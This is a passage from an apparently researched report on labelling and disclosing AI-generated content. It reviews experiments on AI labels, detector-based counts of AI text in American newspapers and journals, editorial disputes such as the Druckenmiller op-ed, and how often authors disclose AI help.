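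An American experiment also found that labeling a message as AI-written did little to change its effect on people's views of a policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 1,601 people read an AI-written message in July 2024 about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

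Inattention can't explain this result, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The sample was only large enough to detect differences of about three points or more, so a smaller effect is possible. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust, which could be why this label, unlike the British one, had no significant effect on perceived accuracy. Disclosure barely weakened the message, which is reassuring for campaigners but less so for legislators who hope that labels will protect voters from AI-written propaganda.

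Viewers seem to treat a label about how a picture was made as a clue to whether its caption is true, though the label doesn't tell them that. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 with 7,579 Americans, using AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. In the first, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and a "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. Every post was misleading, so the experiments couldn't show whether labels would also make true posts less credible.

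Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, while the other groups saw "AI-Generated" labels on all or most of the AI images.

| Type of post | How labels in the feed changed people's judgements |
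|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Correct more often |
| True claim, AI image | Correct less often |
| False claim, human-made image | Correct less often |
| True claim, human-made image | No measurable change |

Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, which people judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Overall, however, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones, which makes that category less natural than the others.

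*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, reports the same loss of belief in true political posts. Effects on false content are less consistent. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which a label lowered trust in correct information but raised the credibility of misinformation. There is therefore fairly good evidence that an honest publisher can lose some credibility by labelling accurate news. This may not apply to lighter material. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, conclude from existing research that labels don't significantly reduce enjoyment of entertaining content such as humorous videos.

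### What labels do to unlabelled content

The 2023 news study cited earlier found no extra credibility for unlabelled misinformation, but newer experiments with images have found some implied authenticity. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six of the images were AI-made or AI-altered. One group saw no labels, and the other two saw labels on three of those six.

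An "AI-generated" label reduced an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. This increase was statistically significant only for real photographs, where greater trust is a benefit. The increase for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the sample was too small to compare the two increases reliably.

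On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in labelled AI images fell by 0.091 points, and trust in unlabelled ones rose by an estimated 0.011. If those estimates held on a real service, the total mistaken trust would equal the total added doubt when there were about eight unlabelled AI images for every labelled one. This calculation is very rough, because the effect may change when labels are rare.

The two other image experiments support the finding. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants believed false claims more when the claims accompanied human-made pictures. Even perfect AI labelling would not solve this separate problem, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

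Labelling genuine content might help. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking labels in which adding "Verified" labels removed the unearned credibility of unlabelled headlines. They suggest that a "Human-made" label could work similarly. Van Riper's "Photo Vero" was an early version of this idea.

### Whether people stop noticing labels

None of these experiments tested the common assumption that people will ignore AI labels once they see them everywhere. Wang and colleagues showed each person one article once, and they note that repeated labelling might work differently. The German participants saw three labels in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes, which is too short to show what months of labels would do.

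There is some evidence that people overlook labels from the start. Participants in the experiment by Adena and colleagues read only one article, yet they remembered poorly where the picture had come from. This is inattention rather than fatigue, which requires a response that weakens with repetition. To measure fatigue, researchers could vary how often the same people see labels over several weeks, then test whether they still notice the labels and whether the labels still affect their judgement.

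Those two tests could have different results. People might stop noticing the label, or they might notice it and no longer mind. Either way, the label penalty would fall, so label fatigue could increase compliance while making labels less useful to readers.

### Readers, writers and the reasons for silence

In the study described earlier, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the 727 participants to imagine themselves as either readers or writers. The readers' greater demand for disclosure therefore can't be due to the two groups being different kinds of people.

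Readers and writers disagreed most about disclosure when the AI had largely shaped the text. When the writer let the AI take the lead, the odds that a writer would call disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower than a reader's. If 80% of readers wanted disclosure, this would correspond to about 45% of writers. When the writer steered the AI closely, the coefficients in Fang and colleagues' model imply a gap of less than 5%, with the other features of the situation unchanged.

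Two other uses of AI each at least doubled the odds that a reader would want disclosure: relying on it for work the writer could not have matched alone, and pasting in its text with little editing. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text (a job application, a tutorial or a story) made a measurable difference. A rule based on how much AI text remains in the final version would therefore match these readers' judgements better than one based on how hard the writer worked.

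In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (August 2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that did not. Only 52 people finished the survey, most of them highly educated, heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists. Their answers help to identify why people keep quiet about using AI, but not how common each reason is.

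Several respondents feared losing credit for the work they had done themselves. One worried that people would think "that I didn't do any work". Another "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Some would tell colleagues but not clients. One respondent was proud of the result but still wary of the stigma. Others were willing to disclose because they would otherwise have received credit they hadn't earned.

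The fear of losing credit seems justified. Helberger and colleagues report that a general "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that AI produced the whole work. Wei and colleagues' more cautious respondents preferred to explain how they had used AI. Such an explanation would be more accurate than a general label, but it might still reduce trust, because Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even when AI had only proofread.

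AI systems that judge people's work may respond differently. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of research papers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but every reviewer penalised a statement that AI had done all the work.

### Whether the penalty shrinks as AI use spreads

Studies of programmers who review each other's code provide the most direct evidence on whether the penalty for disclosing AI use falls as that use becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company where 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02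 among those who had.

Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A note with each piece stated whether the author had used AI, and a label gave the author's rank. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The estimated penalty in competence ratings was 0.07 standard deviations, and the result rules out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. A junior job title did lower ratings of identical code, so the experiment could detect a bias.

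Some participants may have missed the AI disclosure, because Butler and colleagues did not check whether everyone had noticed it. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of the 238 reviews with written feedback when the author had disclosed using it, and in 7 of 236 when the author had not. Microsoft also sells AI tools, and its engineers may be unusually comfortable with them. Participants rated their comfort with disclosing AI-assisted coding at 6.17 out of 7.

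Neither study shows that using AI made anyone more tolerant. People who see nothing wrong with AI probably adopt it sooner, which would produce the same difference between users and non-users. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller but still present among people who viewed technology favourably. They said in a University of Arizona article that it was unclear whether the penalty would fade.

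The British experiment provides better evidence of cause, because Wang and colleagues gave a random half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The explanation reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.160 points, which implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. They had predicted that the explanation would make the penalty larger. They suggest that it may have made AI seem more normal, but reading a few sentences is a weak substitute for years of using AI.

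The penalty may also depend on whether AI use distinguishes one person from another. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. If this applies more widely, the penalty for disclosure could be largest while only some people use AI, and could persist until audiences expect AI in nearly everything.

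None of these studies repeated the same measurement over several years, so they can't show a trend. In the closest comparison, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations in the American experiment of October 2023 and perceived authenticity by 0.27 in the German one of April 2025. This is very weak evidence that the penalty grew, because the countries, images and questions all differed. Repeating the British experiment with a new random sample would be a much better test. In 2024, 53% of the participants Wang and colleagues asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so there is an early baseline.

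## AI-written text in newspapers

Newspaper publishers who use AI to write articles face the label penalty that these experiments measured, and few of them tell readers that they use it. They also have no long-standing rule for text like their picture desks' rule against altering photographs. Editors have always rewritten reporters' copy without telling readers, so a similar ban would make no sense for prose.

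### How much AI text newspapers publish

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analyses 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The researchers ran each article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that splits a text into segments, estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each segment, and labels the whole text human-written, mixed or AI-generated. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 9.1%.

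Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. The gap is narrower when each newspaper counts equally, with averages of 5.0% for the 24 large papers and 8.5% for the smaller ones. The median smaller paper had only about 3%, so a minority of small papers with very heavy AI use account for much of the difference. AI use also varied by subject, from 4.3% of articles about war and conflict to 27.7% of weather reports.

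These figures depend on the detector. Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with chatbots, and it flagged five (0.10%). At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 187 of the 186,507 articles, or roughly 1% of the 17,059 it flagged. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages (0.01%) from a control period.

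Pangram is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text as AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. If it missed the same share of newspaper articles containing AI text, the true figure for summer 2025 would be between 12% and 17%. News stories differ from abstracts, so this is only a rough indication that 9.1% may be too low.

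A flag also doesn't show how much AI contributed to a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Some of the flagged newspaper articles may therefore have been written by reporters and then copy-edited with AI, a use that many editors would not expect anyone to disclose.

University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* lists four co-authors as working for Pangram, one of them a co-founder. The company benefits from evidence that AI text is common and that its detector can find it. Other researchers' tests found low false positive rates, which makes this conflict of interest less worrying. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 392 of 500 that it had labelled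 AI-generated. A count by GPTZero would probably have been somewhat lower, though still far above zero.

### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Russell and colleagues first read 100 flagged articles and found five that disclosed AI use. The abstract of their July 2026 conference paper still gives that figure. In a later, fuller version of the check, they read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found seven. The larger sample gives the better estimate, a disclosure rate of 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 7%.

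That is about as low as the rate among influencers on Twitter, but the influencers were ignoring a written rule. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two prohibited it, so most papers broke no public promise by not disclosing AI use. The low rate is better evidence that a disclosure norm had not yet formed in local news than that one had collapsed.

Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters who had each published at least three flagged articles, tracing their work back to before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. None of the ten disclosed AI use to readers. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before the release but 40% of those from 2025. The low earlier rate makes it unlikely that the later flags were merely due to an unusual personal style. The researchers chose these reporters because they were heavy users of AI, so they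 don't represent reporters in general.

At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in summer 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged authors were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists had rates below 0.5%. Guests don't work for the paper, and an editor may see only their finished text.

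### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On 24 August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published a guest column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. He criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with whom he had once worked, for intervening in the bond market to hold down yields. Readers noticed phrases typical of chatbots, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management." Some ran the column through the AI detector Pangram, which rated the whole text as AI-written, and posted the result.

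A reporter then asked Druckenmiller about it. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he replied "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator for maths problems. He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He didn't see why its use was relevant, since the column carried his name and message.

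The *Journal*'s editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended Druckenmiller. He said in a statement that what mattered was whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing and credibility to make it. Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the *Journal* had not told readers about the AI use when it published the column, and that it added no note after Druckenmiller confirmed it.

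Gigot holds his own staff to a stricter rule. In a follow-up column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026), he wrote that everything they produce must be original work, with "No letting AI draft a column or editorial." He argued that outside contributors are different because they aren't professional writers and readers want their expertise. The *Journal*'s newsroom and opinion pages have separate standards. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some newsroom staff and the union were worried about the precedent.

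Earlier that month the *Financial Times* had publicly reprimanded the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann for using AI to condense a longer draft of a column before submitting it. After readers became suspicious, the paper added a note to the column disclosing the AI use and stating that its code prohibits using AI in the writing process. On the available accounts, Hausmann used AI for less than Druckenmiller did, yet Druckenmiller received his editor's support.

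In *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, Dhawan (2026) attributes such differences to status and notes that novelists have lost book deals over accusations of AI use. Status probably helped Druckenmiller, since Gigot's test explicitly includes the author's standing. But Hausmann is a prominent Harvard professor, so status can't be the whole explanation. The newspapers also applied different rules. The *Journal*'s opinion editor judged whether the views were Druckenmiller's own, while the *Financial Times* judged how Hausmann had produced the text.

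Druckenmiller's chance of exposure (p in the decision rule) was high, because some readers now run famous authors' columns through AI detectors. The penalty (S) was close to zero. Many people in finance approved, and the economist Claudia Sahm, who had posted one of the Pangram results, called his use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026", according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). Another investor in his position would have little reason to disclose AI use to *Journal* readers.

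### What other opinion editors allow

Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) quotes its media editor calling the case a "precedent-setting moment". Other editors have not followed the precedent so far, at least in public. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would take the same approach, and none of those who replied would (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The *Los Angeles Times* lets outside writers use AI for research but not to generate text, and *USA Today* accepts only basic spelling and grammar checks.

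Abu-Fadel doesn't say how many of the 24 replied, and an editor who quietly accepted AI drafts would have had good reason not to reply. The replies also describe policy rather than practice, as Campbell's interviews with picture editors did. Megan Schrader of the *Denver Post* was certain that her paper had unknowingly published AI-written pieces even though it screens submissions with a detector.

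A count by the news site Semafor suggests that she is not alone. The site ran a month of guest columns from the *Times*, the *Post* and the *Journal* through the AI detector Pangram (Albergotti, 2026, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*). Of 310 pieces, the detector rated 10 as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. It found no sign of AI in the remaining 260, or 84%.

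Of the 50 flagged pieces, 12 appeared in the *New York Times*, 17 in the *Washington Post* and 21 in the *Journal*. The *Times* prohibits AI in drafting guest essays, and the *Post* makes guest writers confirm that their text was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". If most of the flags are right, these rules have not kept AI text out. Neither paper commented on the flagged pieces.

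One of the *Post*'s flagged authors, the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell, told Semafor that the essay came from his own thinking and that he then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. Pangram had rated his essay 100% AI-written. An outsider can't tell whether Pangram overstated the AI's part or Schnell understated it.

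| Newspaper | Rule for guest writers | Case in 2026 | Newspaper's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | AI help allowed if the argument is the author's own | Druckenmiller confirmed using AI | Defended him and added no note |
| *Financial Times* | No AI in the writing process | Hausmann used AI to condense his draft | Added a note about the breach |
| *Washington Post* | Writers must confirm they did not use AI | Schnell said he used ChatGPT for refinements | No comment on the flagged pieces |
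| *New York Times* | No generative AI, even for editing | Alex Preston admitted that AI had added passages resembling another paper's book review | Added an editor's note |

### A denial that nobody can check

The *Times* tightened its rule in May 2026, after the Preston case and other disputes. Contributors may no longer let generative AI write or steer any of their text, or even tidy and reword sentences they wrote themselves. This is the strictest of the four rules and the closest to the ban on altering photographs, because it applies whether or not the AI's changes mattered.

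On 25 November the *Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that rated more than 70% of the essay as AI-written, and Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result. Alpert denied using AI for the essay or for any of the other articles Dupré asked about. He said he knew the paper's rules, had written the essay himself and had revised it several times with the paper's editors. The *Times* did not respond to Dupré's questions.

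Pangram rated several of Alpert's other 2026 articles as more than 90% AI-written, but his articles from the 2010s as entirely human. The older results suggest that his natural style does not confuse the detector. Alpert replied that his writing had changed a lot since then. If his current style does confuse the detector, the other 2026 results add little evidence, because the same error would recur in each article. He also said he had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. Pangram's very low false positive rate means it is unlikely to misjudge any one human-written text, but that rate was measured on texts no AI tool had touched.

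A picture editor in this position could ask for the raw file, but an essay has no such original. Alpert asked whether writers must now document how they write in case they have to defend themselves. Drafts or a saved version history would be the nearest equivalent to a raw file, but they are weaker evidence because a person can retype a chatbot's text by hand.

### Is AI any different from a ghostwriter?

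Gigot's best argument was a comparison with speechwriters. Politicians and chief executives have long published columns written by their staff or hired consultants, and newspapers have seldom disclosed it. Readers of a guest column by a senator or an investor most want to know who holds the view and will answer for it. The byline identifies that person, but it has never guaranteed that he or she chose the words.

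Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, wants publications to generally disclose AI composition, with bylines such as "By Susie Smith and Claude". But he thinks readers roughly understand how guest columns come about, so disclosure is less pressing there as long as editors know who or what did the writing and make sure the named author stands behind every word.

A rule that covers only AI would also be unfair, because it would favour people who can afford staff. It could apply to a writer who used a chatbot only to shorten a draft, but not to one whose ghostwriter supplied much of the column's reasoning. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* told Nieman Lab that it would be hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their writing with AI when newspapers already publish columns written by executives' communications teams. She still objected to letting AI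 produce the argument or the draft.

In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the media critic Dan Kennedy accepts the comparison between AI and human ghostwriters but draws the opposite conclusion, proposing that newspapers disclose both. This is a good reply, because the comparison shows only that hiding AI help is no worse than hiding a ghostwriter, not that either is acceptable. Kennedy adds that disclosure would, and should, weaken the author's case with readers. Authors would resist disclosure for the same reason.

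Another reply is that an author may have less control over a chatbot than over a person. A ghostwriter usually interviews the author and can ask what they mean. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and AI models turned their input into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of them, mostly in minor ways. The paragraphs may already have been accurate, or people may have approved them without much thought. The second possibility would undermine Tofel's condition, because an author who barely reads a text can hardly stand behind every word.

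Cost also limits how many columns an office can produce with hired writers, but a chatbot can draft one for every newspaper in the country in an afternoon. The comparison is therefore strongest for someone like Druckenmiller, whose views editors already know, and weakest for an unknown contributor.

Newspapers tacitly accept undisclosed ghostwriting. If editors come to treat AI as another kind of ghostwriter, they could also tacitly accept its undisclosed use in guest columns without changing the paper's rules for staff.

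### Newsrooms that let AI write

Some newsrooms have told readers that AI drafts their articles. The best-known is Cleveland.com and its newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, whose editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the post the following January. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters gather the facts, and the specialist has a chatbot turn them into an article and then checks the result. *AI Didn't Write This* quotes Quinn as saying that editors also review each article, reporters have the final say, and the system frees about a day a week for reporting.

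These articles pair the reporter's name with the byline "Advance Local Express Desk". A note at the bottom says that staff reviewed the article and that it was "produced with assistance from AI tools", according to SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*. The paper deserves credit for disclosing its use of AI, but the wording is vague. A reader could take "assistance" to mean spell-checking, and the byline doesn't mention AI. The disclosure did little to calm critics elsewhere in the news industry, so the paper faced a label penalty that less open papers avoided.

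The Media Copilot, a site about AI in the media, is more explicit about its use of AI. It published Abu-Fadel's article on the opinion editors under the byline "The Copilot", which it describes as a generative AI writer, and named her as the editor. The site says in a note that AI drafts such posts and people then edit them carefully. The *Journal*'s newsroom, which uses AI for summaries and translations, promises on its website that a journalist reviews any work with "AI inputs" before publication.

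A newspaper that says a journalist reviewed its AI-written text is promising that the text is accurate, and readers have some reason to doubt that promise. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human-written. This shows that a publisher's name on AI text doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it properly, though it doesn't show that careful review fails, because many of those newspapers may have had no system like Cleveland's.

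Readers may want a label even when a journalist has reviewed the text. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news, although EU law exempts text under human editorial control. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that readers ask for more disclosure than writers do.

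In *KI-skam kan gjøre journalistikken mindre åpen*, Vold (2026) and two co-authors, one a member of Norway's press council, argue that journalists must be free to let AI write whole paragraphs. They fear that judging a journalist's independence by the number of AI-generated words will produce more shame and less openness, a label penalty imposed by colleagues instead of readers.

### Ban, disclosure or responsibility

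Large American papers' written rules for guest columns are moving toward a ban on AI-written text. The *Times* made its rule stricter in 2026, and the editors who answered Nieman Lab rejected AI-written submissions outright. Few of them offered to publish such pieces with a label, so papers are increasingly prohibiting AI text instead of requiring disclosure, much as they did with altered news photographs in the 1990s.

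Compliance and punishment have not kept pace. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of opinion pieces that Pangram flagged at the three national papers rose from 0.1% to 3.4%, and almost none disclosed AI use. Semafor's figure of 16% for August 2026 covers only guest writers, so it doesn't prove a further rise. Editors acted against Preston and Hausmann after others had raised concerns, but did not respond publicly to most of the flagged pieces. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) describes how readers with detectors now do the searching. They will mostly check famous authors and provocative columns, and few will test routine copy such as a small-town weather report.

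For outside contributors only, the *Journal* has replaced disclosure with responsibility for the argument. Like *National Geographic*'s defence of the moved pyramids, this test leaves the judgement to an editor who wants to publish. The photographers' ban was easier to apply consistently, because two editors who compare a photograph with its raw file will agree on whether someone removed a man. A ban on AI text lacks this advantage, since editors may never agree on whether a contributor used a chatbot.

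Opinion pages will therefore most likely end up with a strict rule that editors enforce when a case becomes embarrassing, and with a good deal of AI editing that they don't look for. Disclosure norms in local news could still harden or erode, because most local papers have yet to state a rule. Russell and colleagues plan to repeat their disclosure checks, and a second count would show whether the 3.5% was a low starting point or the normal level.

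## Scholarly journals: a widely adopted rule that few authors follow

Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues examined had no public AI policy. Scholarly publishers wrote rules much earlier. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, said that AI could not be an author and that researchers must disclose their use of it.

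### The rule and its effect on AI use

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those (3,556 journals) allowed AI if authors disclosed it. Another 27 banned it, including the *Annals of Mathematics*. Only two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and one explained that its office could not screen for AI consistently. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

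He and Bu then estimated AI use in 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. They counted the adjectives in each group of abstracts and calculated which mixture of human and AI writing best explained the counts. Suppose people use "pivotal" 10 times per 100,000 words and chatbots use it 50 times. A group of abstracts with 18 uses per 100,000 words would be about 20% AI text, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. The real calculation uses all the adjectives together. It can't identify individual AI-written papers or distinguish text that AI polished from text it drafted.

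By this measure, AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without policies, and the difference was not statistically significant. He and Bu's title treats this as a failure, but nearly all the policies allowed AI help with writing, so there was little reason to expect them to slow that growth. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. Their comparison is good evidence that the policies did not discourage AI use, but it can't show whether the policies made authors more open about it.

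### What the 0.1% figure counts

He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for the names of AI tools and for typical disclosure phrases. They then used a language model to classify whether each matching passage disclosed AI help with the writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed such help.

This figure doesn't measure what share of AI users followed the rule, because the 75,172 papers include many whose authors used no AI and others in journals that didn't require disclosure. Some authors used AI only for grammar checks, which many policies exempt. More than half of the papers appeared in 2023, some of them written before ChatGPT existed. The search also couldn't find disclosures made only in a cover letter or submission form.

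A compliance rate should measure the share of likely AI users who disclose. He and Bu estimated that in early 2025 about one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it, a rate of roughly 2.5%. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal that requires disclosure. An AI detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles, and six of those (3.1%) disclosed AI use. True compliance was probably a little higher, because some of the flagged articles predate the journal's rule and some were probably false positives. Still, both estimates are close to the 3.5% found in newspapers, most of which had no rule.

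Authors seem more willing to tell an editor that they used AI. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) asks authors about AI use when they submit a manuscript. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that a detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 submissions, while 9% of authors disclosed AI use. Even if every author who disclosed was in the flagged group, they would make up only a quarter of it.

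### How the question is asked

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found many more published disclosures than He and Bu did. In a random sample of engineering articles, the share disclosing AI help with the writing rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. Most of these articles came from Elsevier, which asks authors to include a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. In 2025, 7.0% of its articles had one, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. He and Bu sampled mostly open-access papers, so they probably missed many of Elsevier's.

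Two medical publishers require every author to answer a question about AI. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to the BMJ Group's journals in 2024 disclosed AI use. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that the share at the JAMA Network's journals rose from 1.71% in August 2023 to 5.97% in October 2025.

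The highest disclosure rates come from computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 64% of the papers they examined from ICLR and 40% of those from EMNLP, two large AI conferences.

| Papers | Where authors disclose | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, publishers other than Elsevier, 2025 | Varies | 1.3% |
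| Engineering, Elsevier, 2025 | Separate declaration in the paper | 7.0% |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | Mandatory question at submission | 5.7% |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 | Mandatory question at submission | 3.3% |
| EMNLP accepted papers, 2025 | Main text or submission checklist | 40% |
| ICLR submissions, 2026 | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

The comparison between engineering publishers is the best evidence that a dedicated place for disclosure helps, because the field and year are the same. But the medical journals' low disclosure rates show that a mandatory question isn't enough. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. Those surveys covered any use, not use in a particular manuscript, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the large gap between reported use and disclosure.

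Computer scientists may disclose more because they use AI more, or because AI is more acceptable in their field. Also, once most papers have a disclosure statement, an author who adds one no longer stands out, which fits Bicchieri's account of social norms.

### What computer scientists want disclosed

Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies, and that 29 of those policies borrowed closely from the policies of four professional societies. Although AI tools had improved enormously since early 2023, the societies had revised their policies only one to four times, mostly in minor ways. None of the four specified what details a disclosure should contain.

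Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating was 2.95. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with little supervision, and fell by nearly as much when the author did most of the work. The table compares some of these ratings with the uses that authors disclosed.

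| Use of AI | Average rating | Share of ICLR disclosures | Share of EMNLP disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclose using AI to polish text, the use their colleagues care about least. Far more people use AI to polish text than to generate data, so this pattern doesn't prove that authors hide the more important uses. But they may also find polishing easier to admit, and those who disclose only polishing may have had more substantial help.

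Many of the disclosures seem to be a formality. About 71% of the respondents expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work in the statement, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and Pangram rated it as AI-written. The 64% rate is therefore evidence that authors have learned to include a statement, but not that the statements are accurate.

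### A form that asks for details

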